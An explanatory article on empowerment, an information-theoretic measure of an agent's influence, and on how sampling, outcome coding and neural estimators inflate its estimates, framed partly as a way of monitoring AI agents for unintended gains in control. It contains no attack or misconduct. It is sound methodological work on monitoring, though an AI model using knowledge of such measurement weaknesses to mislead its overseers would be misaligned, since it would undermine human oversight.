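# Errors that inflate estimates of an agent's empowerment

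## What empowerment measures and why it should ignore noise

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent will later observe. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable outcomes has one bit of empowerment, an agent that can choose among four has two bits, and an agent whose actions make no difference has none. An agent is anything that can both act and sense, from a bacterium to a language model that operates a web browser. Researchers first used empowerment to get sensible behaviour out of simulated creatures and robots that had no goal, and later to estimate how capable language-model agents are. The later use matters for AI safety because an AI system that gains access or control nobody meant it to have should show a rise in empowerment. An estimate that is high for the wrong reason therefore looks like a gain in power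 that never took place.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in two papers in 2005. In *Empowerment*, they looked for a single score that could rank situations for any organism. Sugar matters to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and in each case more of it means more options. They modelled the score on mobility in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* points out that counting actions is too crude, because an agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control. Empowerment therefore measures how many different results the agent can choose between, and how dependably. The definitions below follow *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a general introduction to the work.

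### Mutual information, channel capacity and empowerment

The mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If X has N equally likely values, this comes to log₂ N bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, after one learns X. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

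I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

and it gives the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about the other.

A channel, in this theory, is anything that turns an input into an output with certain probabilities p(y|x). A telephone line is one example. How much information gets through depends partly on how the sender uses the line, so Shannon's theory takes the best case. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input:

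C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Klyubin and his co-authors treated the agent's body and surroundings as such a channel, with the action as the signal sent and the later sensor reading as the signal received. The empowerment of an agent in state s is the capacity of that channel,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the action and S′ is the later state or observation. To look further ahead, one replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions, fixed in advance, and treats the whole sequence as one long action.

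In a deterministic world, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculated this for an agent on an open grid that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but most end in a cell that another sequence also reaches, and these duplicates don't increase empowerment.

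### A room with four buttons

Chance changes the calculation. For example, a room has a screen and four buttons that each open a different door. Whichever button the agent presses, the screen then shows a random number from a set of 1,024.

After each press, the agent observes an open door and a number. There are 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 such combinations, all equally likely if the agent uses the buttons equally often, so the entropy of the outcome is 12 bits. Knowing which button the agent pressed determines the door but not the number, which leaves log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The mutual information is therefore 12 − 10 = 2 bits. No other way of choosing buttons gives more mutual information, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits.

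If the wires behind the buttons are cut, the doors stay shut while the screen goes on showing random numbers. The entropy of the outcome is 10 bits, and it is still 10 bits when the button is known, so empowerment is 0. The random number adds the same 10 bits to both terms and cancels in the subtraction. A screen with a million possible numbers would add about 20 bits to each term, and empowerment would still be 2 bits with working buttons and 0 with cut wires.

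| Room | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy left once the button is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live buttons, random screen | 12 bits | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead buttons, random screen | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Live buttons, no screen | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead buttons, no screen | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment also depends on how finely the calculation distinguishes the states s. Suppose the doors are out of use and the four buttons add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the random number, wrapping round at the top of the range. If the agent cannot see the number beforehand, its empowerment is 0, because every button produces the same even spread over the 1,024 numbers. If the screen displays the number before the press, the four buttons lead to four distinguishable results and empowerment is 2 bits again. Salge and colleagues give the general rule as an inequality, in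 which average empowerment never falls, and may rise, when the calculation can tell more states of the world apart, so lumping different states together can hide the agent's influence.

### Noise that blurs an action's effect

The number on the screen does not lower empowerment because it does not affect the doors. Noise that interferes with the effect of an action does lower it. Suppose a two-way switch leaves a lamp in the wrong state one time in ten. If the agent uses both positions equally often, the lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the position of the switch is still uncertain by −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. That leaves a capacity of 0.53 bits, so a failure rate of 10% removes nearly half the agent's empowerment. At a failure rate of 25% the capacity is 0.19 bits, and at 50% it is 0. A switch that fails every time has a capacity of 1 bit, because the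 agent can use it backwards.

Using every action equally often is best in these examples, but not in general. If two of the four buttons open the same door, an agent that presses all four equally often gets 1.5 bits, while one that opens the three doors equally often gets log₂ 3, or 1.58. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to find the best distribution. It starts from equal probabilities, measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, shifts probability towards the actions that differ most, and repeats until the estimate converges.

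*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) examined what happens when some places are noisier than others. The researchers simulated two round agents on a flat plane. At each step an agent turned by up to 45 degrees and accelerated. The second agent always started from the same spot, and the first started from many different positions, moving north-east. The second agent turned at random at every step in one version, travelled in a straight line in another, and stood still as an obstacle in a third. For each starting position, the researchers ran 625 sequences of four turns ten times each, and used those 6,250 runs to estimate the capacity of the channel from the first agent's turns to its final position and velocity.

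Empowerment was the same everywhere that the two agents could not meet. On a possible collision course, it fell slightly if the second agent was fixed or moved in a straight line, and substantially if the second agent moved at random. The researchers concluded that unpredictability, more than the collision itself, caused the loss. When the first agent always chose the turn that led to the most empowered state, it ran into the predictable agent from most starting points but into the random one on only three of the plotted paths. The first agent's empowerment rose if the two already overlapped at the start, because they sprang apart with extra speed and it could partly steer that push. The rise was smaller when the other agent was unpredictable.

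This is a single toy world, and the method approximates its physics by a linear channel with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The definition implies that such noise must lower empowerment, so the example is better read as a demonstration of the definition than as independent evidence for it. Salge and colleagues note that an agent computes its empowerment from its own model of the world, so a neighbour on a fixed route that the model fails to predict has the same effect as a truly random one. An agent that can't predict the route can therefore underestimate its empowerment.

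### Why a reward for novelty behaves differently

Empowerment is one of several scores that researchers use as intrinsic motivation, a drive that needs no external reward. Many of the others concern novelty or learning, and some of them give a random screen a high value. One example is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what it saw. Once the agent has learned how the room works, it gets no reward from live buttons without a screen, because it knows which door will open, but it gets 10 bits on average from every press of dead buttons with a screen, however long it continues. Surprise therefore ranks the two rooms in the opposite order from empowerment. A reward for observations the agent has never seen before would eventually run out, but in the dead room the agent would need about 7,700 presses on average to see all 1,024 numbers.

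Some versions of curiosity don't have this weakness. Salge and colleagues write that in the artificial curiosity of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent avoids both the fully predictable and the purely random. They see such drives as complements to empowerment, because curiosity leads an agent to explore and empowerment identifies good places to be once the agent knows the local rules.

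*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) compares estimates of empowerment with simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is. One of its tests uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. There, the entropy of the states an agent visited had a rank correlation of −0.71 with its reward, so agents that visited more varied states tended to do worse. Estimated empowerment had a correlation of +0.71. These correlations come from only six combinations of model and domain, and in one of the two domains the empowerment estimates also ranked the weaker models higher.

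### What an exact value depends on

The maximum in the definition runs over every possible way of choosing actions, including ways the agent never uses. Computing it requires the interventional distribution, which is the distribution of outcomes when the action is set from outside instead of chosen by the agent for its own reasons. Mutual information is symmetric, so on its own it can't distinguish the button's effect on the door from the door's effect on the button. Klyubin and colleagues argue that capacity is a causal quantity because it presupposes complete control over the input. According to Salge and colleagues, a record of past actions and outcomes is enough only when one can rule out a common cause and any influence of the outcome on the action. If an agent always heard a lock click and then pressed the matching button, the record would show perfect agreement even though the button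 had no effect on the lock.

Calculating empowerment exactly also requires the true transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the present state and the action. A wiring diagram supplies them for the button room, but nobody has one for a robot or a web browser, so someone has to learn a model from data. Salge and colleagues treat that learning as separate from the definition of empowerment. They distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and its world, from the agent's own approximation, whose accuracy depends on its model. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) extended the measure to continuous states, using sample outcomes from a model that assumed Gaussian noise. The assumption matters because an agent with continuous actions, perfect sensors and no noise could encode unlimited information in the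 decimal places of a single movement, which would make its capacity infinite.

### Effective empowerment

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Nobody can list all its possible actions, let alone maximise over them. Song and colleagues estimate a different quantity, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent actually follows. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses; here it consists of the language model together with its prompt. For an action a_t in state s_t and a later state s_*,

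I(a_t; s_* | s_t) = average of log₂ [ P(s_* | s_t, a_t) / P(s_* | s_t) ].

The ratio compares how likely the later state was given the action with how likely it was without knowing the action. The delay before s_* follows a geometric distribution, in which a delay of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the average delay is nine steps, and sooner states count for more than later ones. The result is then averaged over the states the agent visits. EELMA estimates empowerment from text using neural networks.

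The main difference between effective empowerment and capacity is that effective empowerment involves no maximisation. In the room with live buttons, capacity is 2 bits whatever the agent does. An agent that presses one button 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a one-step effective empowerment of 0.24 bits. An agent that knows which door it wants and always presses that button has 0 bits, although it could open any door. A low value can therefore reflect either a lack of options or a settled purpose, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. The two measures also treat later steps differently. Capacity over n steps assumes that the agent can commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas effective empowerment measures the effect of a single action, after which the agent carries on as usual. Any randomness in its later choices then counts as noise that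 obscures the effect of the first action.

Song and colleagues measured the gap between effective empowerment and its maximum in two small text-based games, where they could estimate the maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. They varied the number of boxes in a grid from four to seven, and the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, from three to five. As the games became harder, effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, and the agents' average reward fell too. Agents that reasoned step by step before acting scored 0.19 bits in the grid and 0.29 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.01 and 0.09 bits without that reasoning. An error of a tenth of a bit would be about half the difference between the two kinds of agent.

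### Inflation and where it enters

Inflation is the amount by which an estimate exceeds the agent's true influence. If an estimator returns 0.3 bits for the dead buttons, whose true empowerment is 0, the inflation is 0.3 bits. An estimate that is itself a mutual information between four buttons and an outcome cannot exceed 2 bits, because the choice of button carries no more than that. This limit rises quickly with the horizon. Ten presses in a row allow about a million sequences, so an estimate for the dead buttons could reach 20 bits.

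The choice of what counts as an outcome can inflate empowerment. In the grid world of Klyubin and colleagues, the agent's five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere if its sensor detects only its own position. If the world also contains a box that the agent can push, and the sensor detects the box's position too, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. That increase reflects real influence over the box. But Salge and colleagues also consider a sensor that records every action the agent has taken. Each sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of sequences, whatever effect the actions have on the rest of the world. With such a log attached to the dead buttons, the agent has 2 bits of control over the log, but interpreting this as power over the room overstates that power by 2 bits.

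The model of the world can also introduce errors. A learned model or a simulator may leave out real noise, or respond to actions that would have no effect in reality, and even an exact calculation gives a wrong answer if the model is wrong. The estimator adds its own errors because it has to approximate the logarithms and averages in the definition. InfoNCE, for example, does this only indirectly, by training a network to pick the true outcome from a batch of others.

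Even a sound method can overestimate empowerment if the data are flawed. The agent may have acted on cues about what was going to happen anyway, so its actions seem to cause outcomes it only anticipated. The log may also be too short. After a dozen presses of buttons that don't affect the numbers on a screen, most of the numbers will have appeared only once, and each will seem to be caused by the button pressed just before it.

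## How counting too few samples turns noise into control

People estimating empowerment usually have a log of what an agent did, but not the true transition probabilities. The simplest approach is the plug-in estimator, which counts the transitions in the log and treats their frequencies as the true probabilities. Early empowerment studies didn't need it because, as Jung and colleagues point out, they started from known probabilities. When the log is short, the estimator gives a positive value even for an agent whose actions have no effect.

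### From a log of presses to a figure in bits

Suppose the log comes from the room with four buttons and a random screen. The experimenter counts how often each outcome s′ followed each button a, and divides by the number of times the agent pressed that button:

p̂(s′|a) = N(a, s′) / N(a).

The hat marks an estimate. The result is a table with one row per button and one column per outcome, and each row adds up to 1.

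The experimenter then runs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the table. In each round, with q(a) as the current weight on button a, the algorithm computes the average outcome distribution r(s′) = Σ q(a) p̂(s′|a). For each button it computes

D(a) = Σ p̂(s′|a) log₂ [ p̂(s′|a) / r(s′) ],

which measures how far the button's outcomes differ from that average. It multiplies each weight by 2 to the power D(a), rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and starts again. This was the only method in use for empowerment when Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, proposed a faster one for continuous actions.

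*Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* (Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha, 2010) gives a rule for when to stop iterating. At every stage, the capacity of the table lies between the weighted average of the D(a) and the largest of them, so once those two are within 0.001 bits of each other, the computed capacity of the table is accurate to 0.001 bits. The paper is about computer security, where the input to the channel is a secret, the output is whatever an attacker can observe, and the capacity is the most that an attacker could learn on average. The mathematics is the same for empowerment, with actions in place of secrets.

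The stopping rule guarantees an accurate capacity estimate for the table, but the table may not describe the room accurately. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) presents the algorithm as a method for channels with known parameters, and the algorithm does not account for whether a table was built from ten presses or ten thousand. Chatzikokolakis and his co-authors prove that the estimate converges to the true capacity as the number of samples and iterations grows, but some error remains with any finite log.

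A room has two buttons that do nothing and a lamp that comes on at random half the time. An experimenter presses each button twice and estimates empowerment from the results. If the lamp came on equally often after both buttons, which has a probability of 3/8, the estimate is 0. If it came on both times after one button and neither time after the other, which has a probability of 1/8, the buttons appear to give perfect control and the estimate is 1 bit. In the remaining half of cases, the lamp came on once after one button and either twice or not at all after the other, and the estimate is 0.32 bits. The average estimate is 0.29 bits, although the true value is 0. This happens even though the estimated chance of a lit lamp averages 0.5 for both buttons over many repetitions, which is correct.

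### Why the error runs upward

Chance errors in the table do not cancel out in the capacity, because capacity is a convex function of the table. This means the capacity of a blend of two tables is never more than the same blend of their capacities.

The proof begins with mutual information for a fixed set of weights q on the buttons. Imagine two versions of the wiring, with channels W₁ and W₂. Before each press, a coin that lands heads with probability λ selects the wiring. An observer who can't see the coin faces the blended channel W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂. An observer who can see it learns, on average, λ I(q, W₁) + (1 − λ) I(q, W₂) bits about which button the agent pressed. The coin alone reveals nothing about the button, since the agent chooses without seeing it, but an extra observation can never reduce what someone learns. Therefore

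I(q, W) ≤ λ I(q, W₁) + (1 − λ) I(q, W₂).

Capacity is the maximum of this quantity over all weights. If q* is the best set of weights for the blended channel, then

C(W) = I(q*, W) ≤ λ I(q*, W₁) + (1 − λ) I(q*, W₂) ≤ λ C(W₁) + (1 − λ) C(W₂).

The last step holds because C(W₁) is the largest value any weights can give for W₁, so it is at least the value q* gives. The same is true for W₂. Capacity is therefore convex too.

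Jensen's inequality extends this from a blend of two channels to an average over any number: the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. The estimated table Ŵ varies from one log to the next. If the experimenter decides in advance how often to press each button, and the presses are independent, then the average of Ŵ is the true table W. It follows that

average of C(Ŵ) ≥ C(average of Ŵ) = C(W).

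This holds on average, so a single log can still give an estimate that is too low if the true capacity is positive. If the true capacity is 0, every error is an overestimate because the estimate can't be negative.

Estimates of effective empowerment can also be too low, because effective empowerment depends on how often the agent chooses each action, and the experimenter has to estimate those frequencies too. With live buttons and no screen, the table is exact once the agent has pressed every button, and the estimate is the entropy of the observed button frequencies. An agent that chooses among four buttons at random will rarely press each exactly ten times in 40 presses, so this entropy averages about 1.95 bits instead of 2. For dead buttons the true value is 0, so any error makes the estimate too high.

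### How large the inflation is

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues derived the size of the error for large samples. If the outcomes have no connection with the actions, a log of N presses with |A| buttons and M possible outcomes gives an average estimate of about

(|A| − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The product (|A| − 1)(M − 1) is the number of independent ways the rows of the table can differ by chance, and ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. For four dead buttons, a screen with 16 numbers and 1,000 presses, the formula gives 45/1,386, or about 0.03 bits. The formula assumes fixed weights, and letting Blahut-Arimoto choose them adds a little more.

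The formula works only if the log is long enough to fill the table many times over. With 1,024 numbers and 40 presses, ten per button, it gives 55 bits, far above the 2-bit limit for four buttons. In a log this short, nearly every press shows a new number. A number that has appeared once has followed only one button, so in the table it looks as if only that button produces it. On average, about 0.6 pairs of presses per log produce the same number after different buttons, and each such pair lowers the estimate by 0.05 bits, so the average estimate is 1.97 bits. More than half of these logs contain no such pair, and in those the dead buttons score exactly 2 bits, the same as live ones.

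The table below gives the average estimate for four dead buttons, pressed equally often and weighted equally. The true value is 0 throughout.

| Total presses | Screen with 16 numbers | Screen with 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.88 bits | 1.97 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.03 bits | 1.42 bits |
| 4,096 | 0.01 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 100,000 | under 0.001 bits | 0.02 bits |

Chatzikokolakis and his co-authors advise taking far more samples than the number of inputs multiplied by the number of outputs. For the larger screen that product is 4,096, and a log of 4,096 samples still inflates the estimate by 0.64 bits. A longer horizon adds rows to the table, just as a larger screen adds columns. Three presses in a row allow 64 sequences, so 1,000 three-press trials with dead buttons and only 16 numbers give an estimate of about 0.8 bits on average. *F-BLEAU* (2019), a paper on the same security problem,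 identifies this as the main weakness of tools that rely on counting, because the number of examples they need becomes too large to gather as the possible inputs and outputs multiply.

The estimate for an agent with no influence is therefore normally small but positive, so it is useful to compare an estimate with the range that chance would produce. If inputs and outputs are unconnected, 2N ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (|A| − 1)(M − 1) degrees of freedom. With dead buttons, 16 numbers and 1,000 presses, 95% of estimates should fall below about 0.044 bits. Shuffling the actions in the log and repeating the estimate gives a similar benchmark without a formula.

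The researchers used their test on Mixminion, an anonymous remailer, which is a server that collects emails and forwards them in a different order so that an observer cannot match senders with recipients. They sent three messages into it in all six possible orders, over 1,000 runs, and recorded the order in which the messages left. Blahut-Arimoto gave a capacity of 0.023 bits. Under these conditions, a server that leaks nothing would score about 0.018 bits on average, and the researchers calculated an upper limit of 0.0355 bits for zero leakage, so they concluded that there was no evidence of a leak. A second experiment, with 10,000 runs and 436 distinguishable outputs, led to the same conclusion.

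The test requires independent runs, and the researchers randomised the order of their trials to keep outside conditions from distorting the result. Consecutive steps of a language-model agent are not independent, because each page it sees depends on what it did before. A thousand steps from 20 sessions therefore provide less evidence than a thousand separate trials. A limit based on N = 1,000 would be too low, and chance alone would exceed it more than 5% of the time.

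### Starting points and outcomes that never repeat

The random screen has a finite set of numbers, so an experimenter who takes enough samples will see repeats, but text may never repeat. Suppose an agent uses a website where every page shows the time to the second and a fresh session code, so no two pages have identical text. If an analyst identifies the starting page by its address but treats the full text of the next page as the outcome, every outcome will appear after exactly one action. The rows of the table will not overlap, and the estimated capacity will be the logarithm of the number of different actions tried, even if none of them had any effect.

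Novel outcomes inflate the estimate when the starting states are pooled, but if the analyst uses the full text for the starting page as well, the estimate is 0 however much control the agent has. Each starting state then occurs once, with one action and one outcome, so there is no other action to compare. When only some starting states repeat, the estimate mixes the two effects. A starting state that occurs twice, with two different actions and two different outcomes, contributes a full bit, while one that occurs once contributes nothing.

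The same problem arises without any sampling error in the continuous worlds that Jung and colleagues studied. Different actions in a deterministic simulation usually lead to at least slightly different states, so every state gets the maximum empowerment. In such cases, Jung and colleagues add a small amount of Gaussian noise, which makes neighbouring outcomes overlap, so tiny differences no longer count as control.

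Song and colleagues tested how varied wording affects estimates of effective empowerment in their text versions of Gridworld, in which an agent moves around a grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite each observation in free prose, with instructions to vary the vocabulary and sentence structure as much as possible. For example, it called the rods of the Tower of Hanoi towers, pegs or platforms, and described empty ones as barren, vacant or clear. The researchers made estimates from both the original and the rewritten text, by direct counting and with EELMA's neural networks. The table gives the mean estimates and, where reported, the root-mean-square error (a typical error for a single state), measured against direct counting on the original text.

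| Method and text | Gridworld: mean | Gridworld: error | Hanoi: mean | Hanoi: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, original | 0.134 bits | benchmark | 0.295 bits | benchmark |
| Counting, rewritten | 0.011 bits | 0.302 bits | 0.082 bits | 0.438 bits |
| EELMA, original | 0.149 bits | 0.056 bits | 0.223 bits | 0.158 bits |
| EELMA, rewritten | 0.155 bits | 0.048 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.127 bits |

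Rewriting the text lowered the counting estimate by 92% in Gridworld and by 72% in the Tower of Hanoi, although the games and the agents' moves stayed the same. This drop is expected if most starting descriptions occur only once. A low estimate from counting strings is therefore no evidence that a language-model agent lacks influence.

There is good evidence that EELMA copes better in Gridworld, but the evidence is unclear for the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's mean on the rewritten text there is 0.025 bits, 0.270 bits below the benchmark mean, yet the reported root-mean-square error is only 0.127 bits. A root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the difference between the means if both average over the same states with the same weights, so the two results must come from different runs or different ways of averaging. The paper doesn't reconcile them. The main text describes EELMA's estimates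 on rewritten text as close to those on the original, whereas the appendix says that its performance in the Tower of Hanoi degrades substantially.

Song and colleagues estimated the benchmark by counting transitions across the recorded games, and the procedure they describe does not correct for sample size. They also calculated the maximum possible empowerment from samples, by running Blahut-Arimoto on frequencies from sampled trajectories. As the Tower of Hanoi grows from three disks to five, the number of configurations rises from 27 to 243. With six possible moves and, for illustration, 10,000 sampled futures from a given position, the bias in the maximum would grow from about 0.01 bits to as much as 0.09. This bias could explain some of the widening gap they found between effective empowerment and its maximum, depending on how many futures they sampled.

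### Corrections and where they fail

The best-known correction, Miller-Madow, subtracts the expected first-order bias from the estimate. For mutual information, that bias is (m_A − 1)(m_S − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where m_A and m_S are the numbers of different actions and outcomes that appear in the log. With dead buttons, 16 numbers and 1,000 presses, the correction removes the 0.03 bits almost exactly.

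The correction breaks down when outcomes are sparse. In 40 presses with 1,024 possible numbers, about 39 different numbers appear, so the correction term is 2.07 bits and the corrected estimate for dead buttons is about −0.1, which one would round up to 0. That is correct for dead buttons, but live buttons with the same screen also end up at about −0.1, because the correction subtracts 2.1 bits from an uncorrected estimate of 2 bits, which was right. The term is accurate only if every action can produce every outcome, and in the live room each combination of door and number can follow only one button. Even without the screen, the correction would subtract 0.16 bits from an estimate that was already exact.

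Lee, Minocha and Böhme (2025) measured how often this happens in *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis*. They tested several estimators on variants of five small programs that leak information about a secret input, using four sample sizes for each variant, which made 88 configurations. They ran each program a million times to approximate the true leakage. Plain counting overestimated the leakage throughout, because it gives outcomes missing from the sample a probability of 0 and gives those that appear too much. In the button room, a number that turns up in 40 presses gets a probability of at least 1/40, about 26 times the true value. With the Miller-Madow term, the estimate was too low in 50 of the 88 configurations, including all of those in which more than 75% of the combinations of secret and output were undetectable.

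Lee and colleagues' alternative comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number they saw only once or twice. The best version underestimated the leakage in only 7 configurations. It was about as accurate as the Miller-Madow term at small sample sizes and less accurate at the largest. Lee and colleagues call an overestimate safe, because in security the danger is missing a leak. Both errors matter to someone checking whether an AI agent has gained power, and an estimator that tends to come out high can create false alarms. In a log of 40 presses, fewer than one number on average appears twice, so the ecological method has almost no data to work with.

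Another approach is to extrapolate over sample size, as biologists do when they measure how much information passes through cells' signalling pathways. Since the first-order bias is proportional to 1/N, one can estimate capacity from the whole log and from random subsets of it, plot the estimates against 1/N, and extend the line to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an infinitely long log. For the screen with 16 numbers, extrapolating from logs of 500 and 1,000 presses gives an estimate close to the true value of 0.

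For the larger screen, the estimates average 1.99 bits from 20 presses and 1.97 from 40, so the extrapolated line ends at 1.96. The extrapolation removes almost none of the bias, and the near-identical estimates could be mistaken for convergence. With 2,048 and 4,096 presses, the averages are 1.04 and 0.64 bits and the line ends at 0.23, which is closer but still wrong. The method needs a log long enough for the bias to shrink in proportion to 1/N, and you can't tell from the estimates of a very short log whether it is long enough.

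The problem comes from a table with too many cells, and merging equivalent states reduces their number. If the experimenter ignores the screen and records only the doors, 40 presses are enough to give exactly 2 bits for live buttons and 0 for dead ones. Merging outcomes never increases the true value, because of the data-processing inequality, which states that transforming a channel's output cannot add information about its input. Chatzikokolakis and his co-authors conclude from this that an analysis that ignores some of the outputs gives a lower bound on the true leakage.

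It is hard to know what to merge. The rewritten Gridworld text kept the coordinates unchanged, so a short program could recover the positions of the agent and the boxes from any wording. Web pages rarely contain details that are this easy to extract. Merging too much hides real influence, such as any effect of the buttons on the number. Merging starting states but leaving outcomes as unique strings inflates the estimate, as in the website example.

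The grouping must also not depend on the data it will summarise. After 40 presses of dead buttons, an experimenter could put all the numbers that followed the first button into one group, those that followed the second into another, and so on. The table would then have four columns instead of 39, and the Miller-Madow term would shrink to 0.16 bits, so the corrected estimate would still be about 1.8 bits. Testing the same groups on new presses would bring the estimate back towards 0.

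## Neural estimators and the limits of lower bounds

Counting doesn't work when almost every description of a state is new, as with text or images. A neural network can learn which descriptions are alike, and researchers can estimate empowerment from how well the network predicts. Many of these methods use a learned model to compute a variational lower bound, a quantity that in expectation cannot exceed the true mutual information. This rules out inflation on average only under certain conditions, and some methods that start from a lower bound report a different quantity.

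### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, estimated empowerment directly from images, with a network that guesses the agent's action from its result. They used a bound that Barber and Agakov had derived earlier. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can write it from the action's side:

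I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

An experimenter who sets the action probabilities knows the first term exactly. The second depends on the true probabilities p(a | s′, s), which are unknown, so a network called a decoder estimates them with q(a | s′, s).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ (p/q) when outcomes follow p, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It follows that the average of log₂ q can never exceed the average of log₂ p, so

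I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s′, s).

The lower bound falls short by exactly the average divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. The method needs no model of the world because transition probabilities enter only through the samples.

In the room with four live buttons, a decoder that gives 97% to the correct button scores 2 + log₂ 0.97 = 1.96 bits, just under the true value of 2. With dead buttons and a random screen, the best decoder gives every button 25% and scores 2 − 2 = 0. A decoder that always gives one button 70% and the others 10% each scores −0.62 bits on average, because any wrongly learned pattern lowers its score on fresh presses more than it raises it.

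The guarantee applies to the average, so a few presses can still give a positive estimate by luck. If the overconfident decoder happens to favour the right button on a single press, it scores 1.49 bits.

The entropy term must also be conditioned on the same starting state as the decoder. Suppose an agent always presses the button that the screen displays. Its choice has no entropy once the screen is known, so the true value is 0. But if the agent presses all four buttons equally often across the log, its overall entropy is 2 bits. An analyst who combines that figure with a decoder that takes the starting screen as input will get an estimate of 2 bits.

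### Scoring a network on its own training data

The proof also assumes that the decoder has not seen the data used to score it. Suppose an experimenter trains a decoder on 40 presses of dead buttons, and no number on the 1,024-number screen appears twice. The decoder can memorise which button came before each number. If it gives 97% to the memorised button, and 25% to every button when the number is new, it scores 1.96 bits on its training data. On fresh presses, it will have memorised about 4% of the numbers, and its guesses for those will usually be wrong, so it averages −0.12 bits. A decoder that gives 100% to each memorised button scores 2 bits on the training data, the same as for live buttons.

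The highest score that any decoder can reach on its training data is the plug-in estimate. The decoder that maximises the average of log₂ q on that data is the table of its frequencies, so the score is the mutual information of the table. The average inflation of 1.97 bits for 40 dead presses therefore also applies to a sufficiently flexible network. A smaller network, or one that stops training early, may not reach it.

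Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, point out that researchers often test neural estimators with a new batch of data at every training step. This makes memorisation impossible, so the results look better than they would with a real log. Their remedy includes a rule for when to stop training, estimates from subsets of the data to show whether the result depends on sample size, and confidence intervals. They report reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, but only when a few hidden variables account for the dependence. That condition is plausible for a simple game but harder to check for web pages.

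*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) describes a stopping rule that divides the data into a training set and a test set. Researchers calculate the estimate on both sets after every pass through the data, find the pass with the highest test estimate, and report the training estimate from that pass. If the agent's buttons do nothing, the test estimate should peak near 0, before the network has memorised much, so the training estimate should be small. The rule limits inflation but doesn't eliminate it, because the reported value still comes from training data and, with a small test set, chance can move the peak to a later pass.

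Other bounds can come out too high even on fresh data. MINE, a widely used neural estimator, trains a network to give each action-outcome pair a score T and uses the inequality

I ≥ average of T over real pairs − log₂ (average of 2^T over shuffled pairs),

where shuffled pairs combine an action with the outcome of some other action. The inequality holds for exact averages, but a sample can easily miss the rare pairs that dominate the second one. For example, suppose the network gives a score of 10 to one shuffled pair in 1,024 and 0 to the rest. The true average of 2^T is about 2, and its logarithm is 1. A sample of 40 shuffled pairs misses the rare one 96% of the time. It then gives an average of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so the estimate is 1 bit too high. SMILE, a variant of MINE that restricts the scores to a fixed range, overestimated high values of mutual information in tests by Abdelaleem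 and colleagues, even with unlimited fresh data.

### What Mohamed and Rezende report as empowerment

Empowerment also requires the best distribution over actions. For a given decoder, Mohamed and Rezende show that the best distribution gives each action sequence a weight of 2^(βu), where u is the average of log₂ q for that sequence. The empowerment of the state is then

E(s) = (1/β) log₂ Σ 2^(βu),

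with the sum running over all action sequences. They introduced β, a positive number, because training could otherwise diverge.

The formula is a lower bound only if β is at least 1. For four dead buttons and a perfect decoder, u = −2 for every button, so E = 2/β − 2. This gives 0 bits when β = 1 but 2 bits when β = 0.5, where live buttons would give 4 bits. An analyst who adjusts β to make training stable may therefore report empowerment that the agent does not have.

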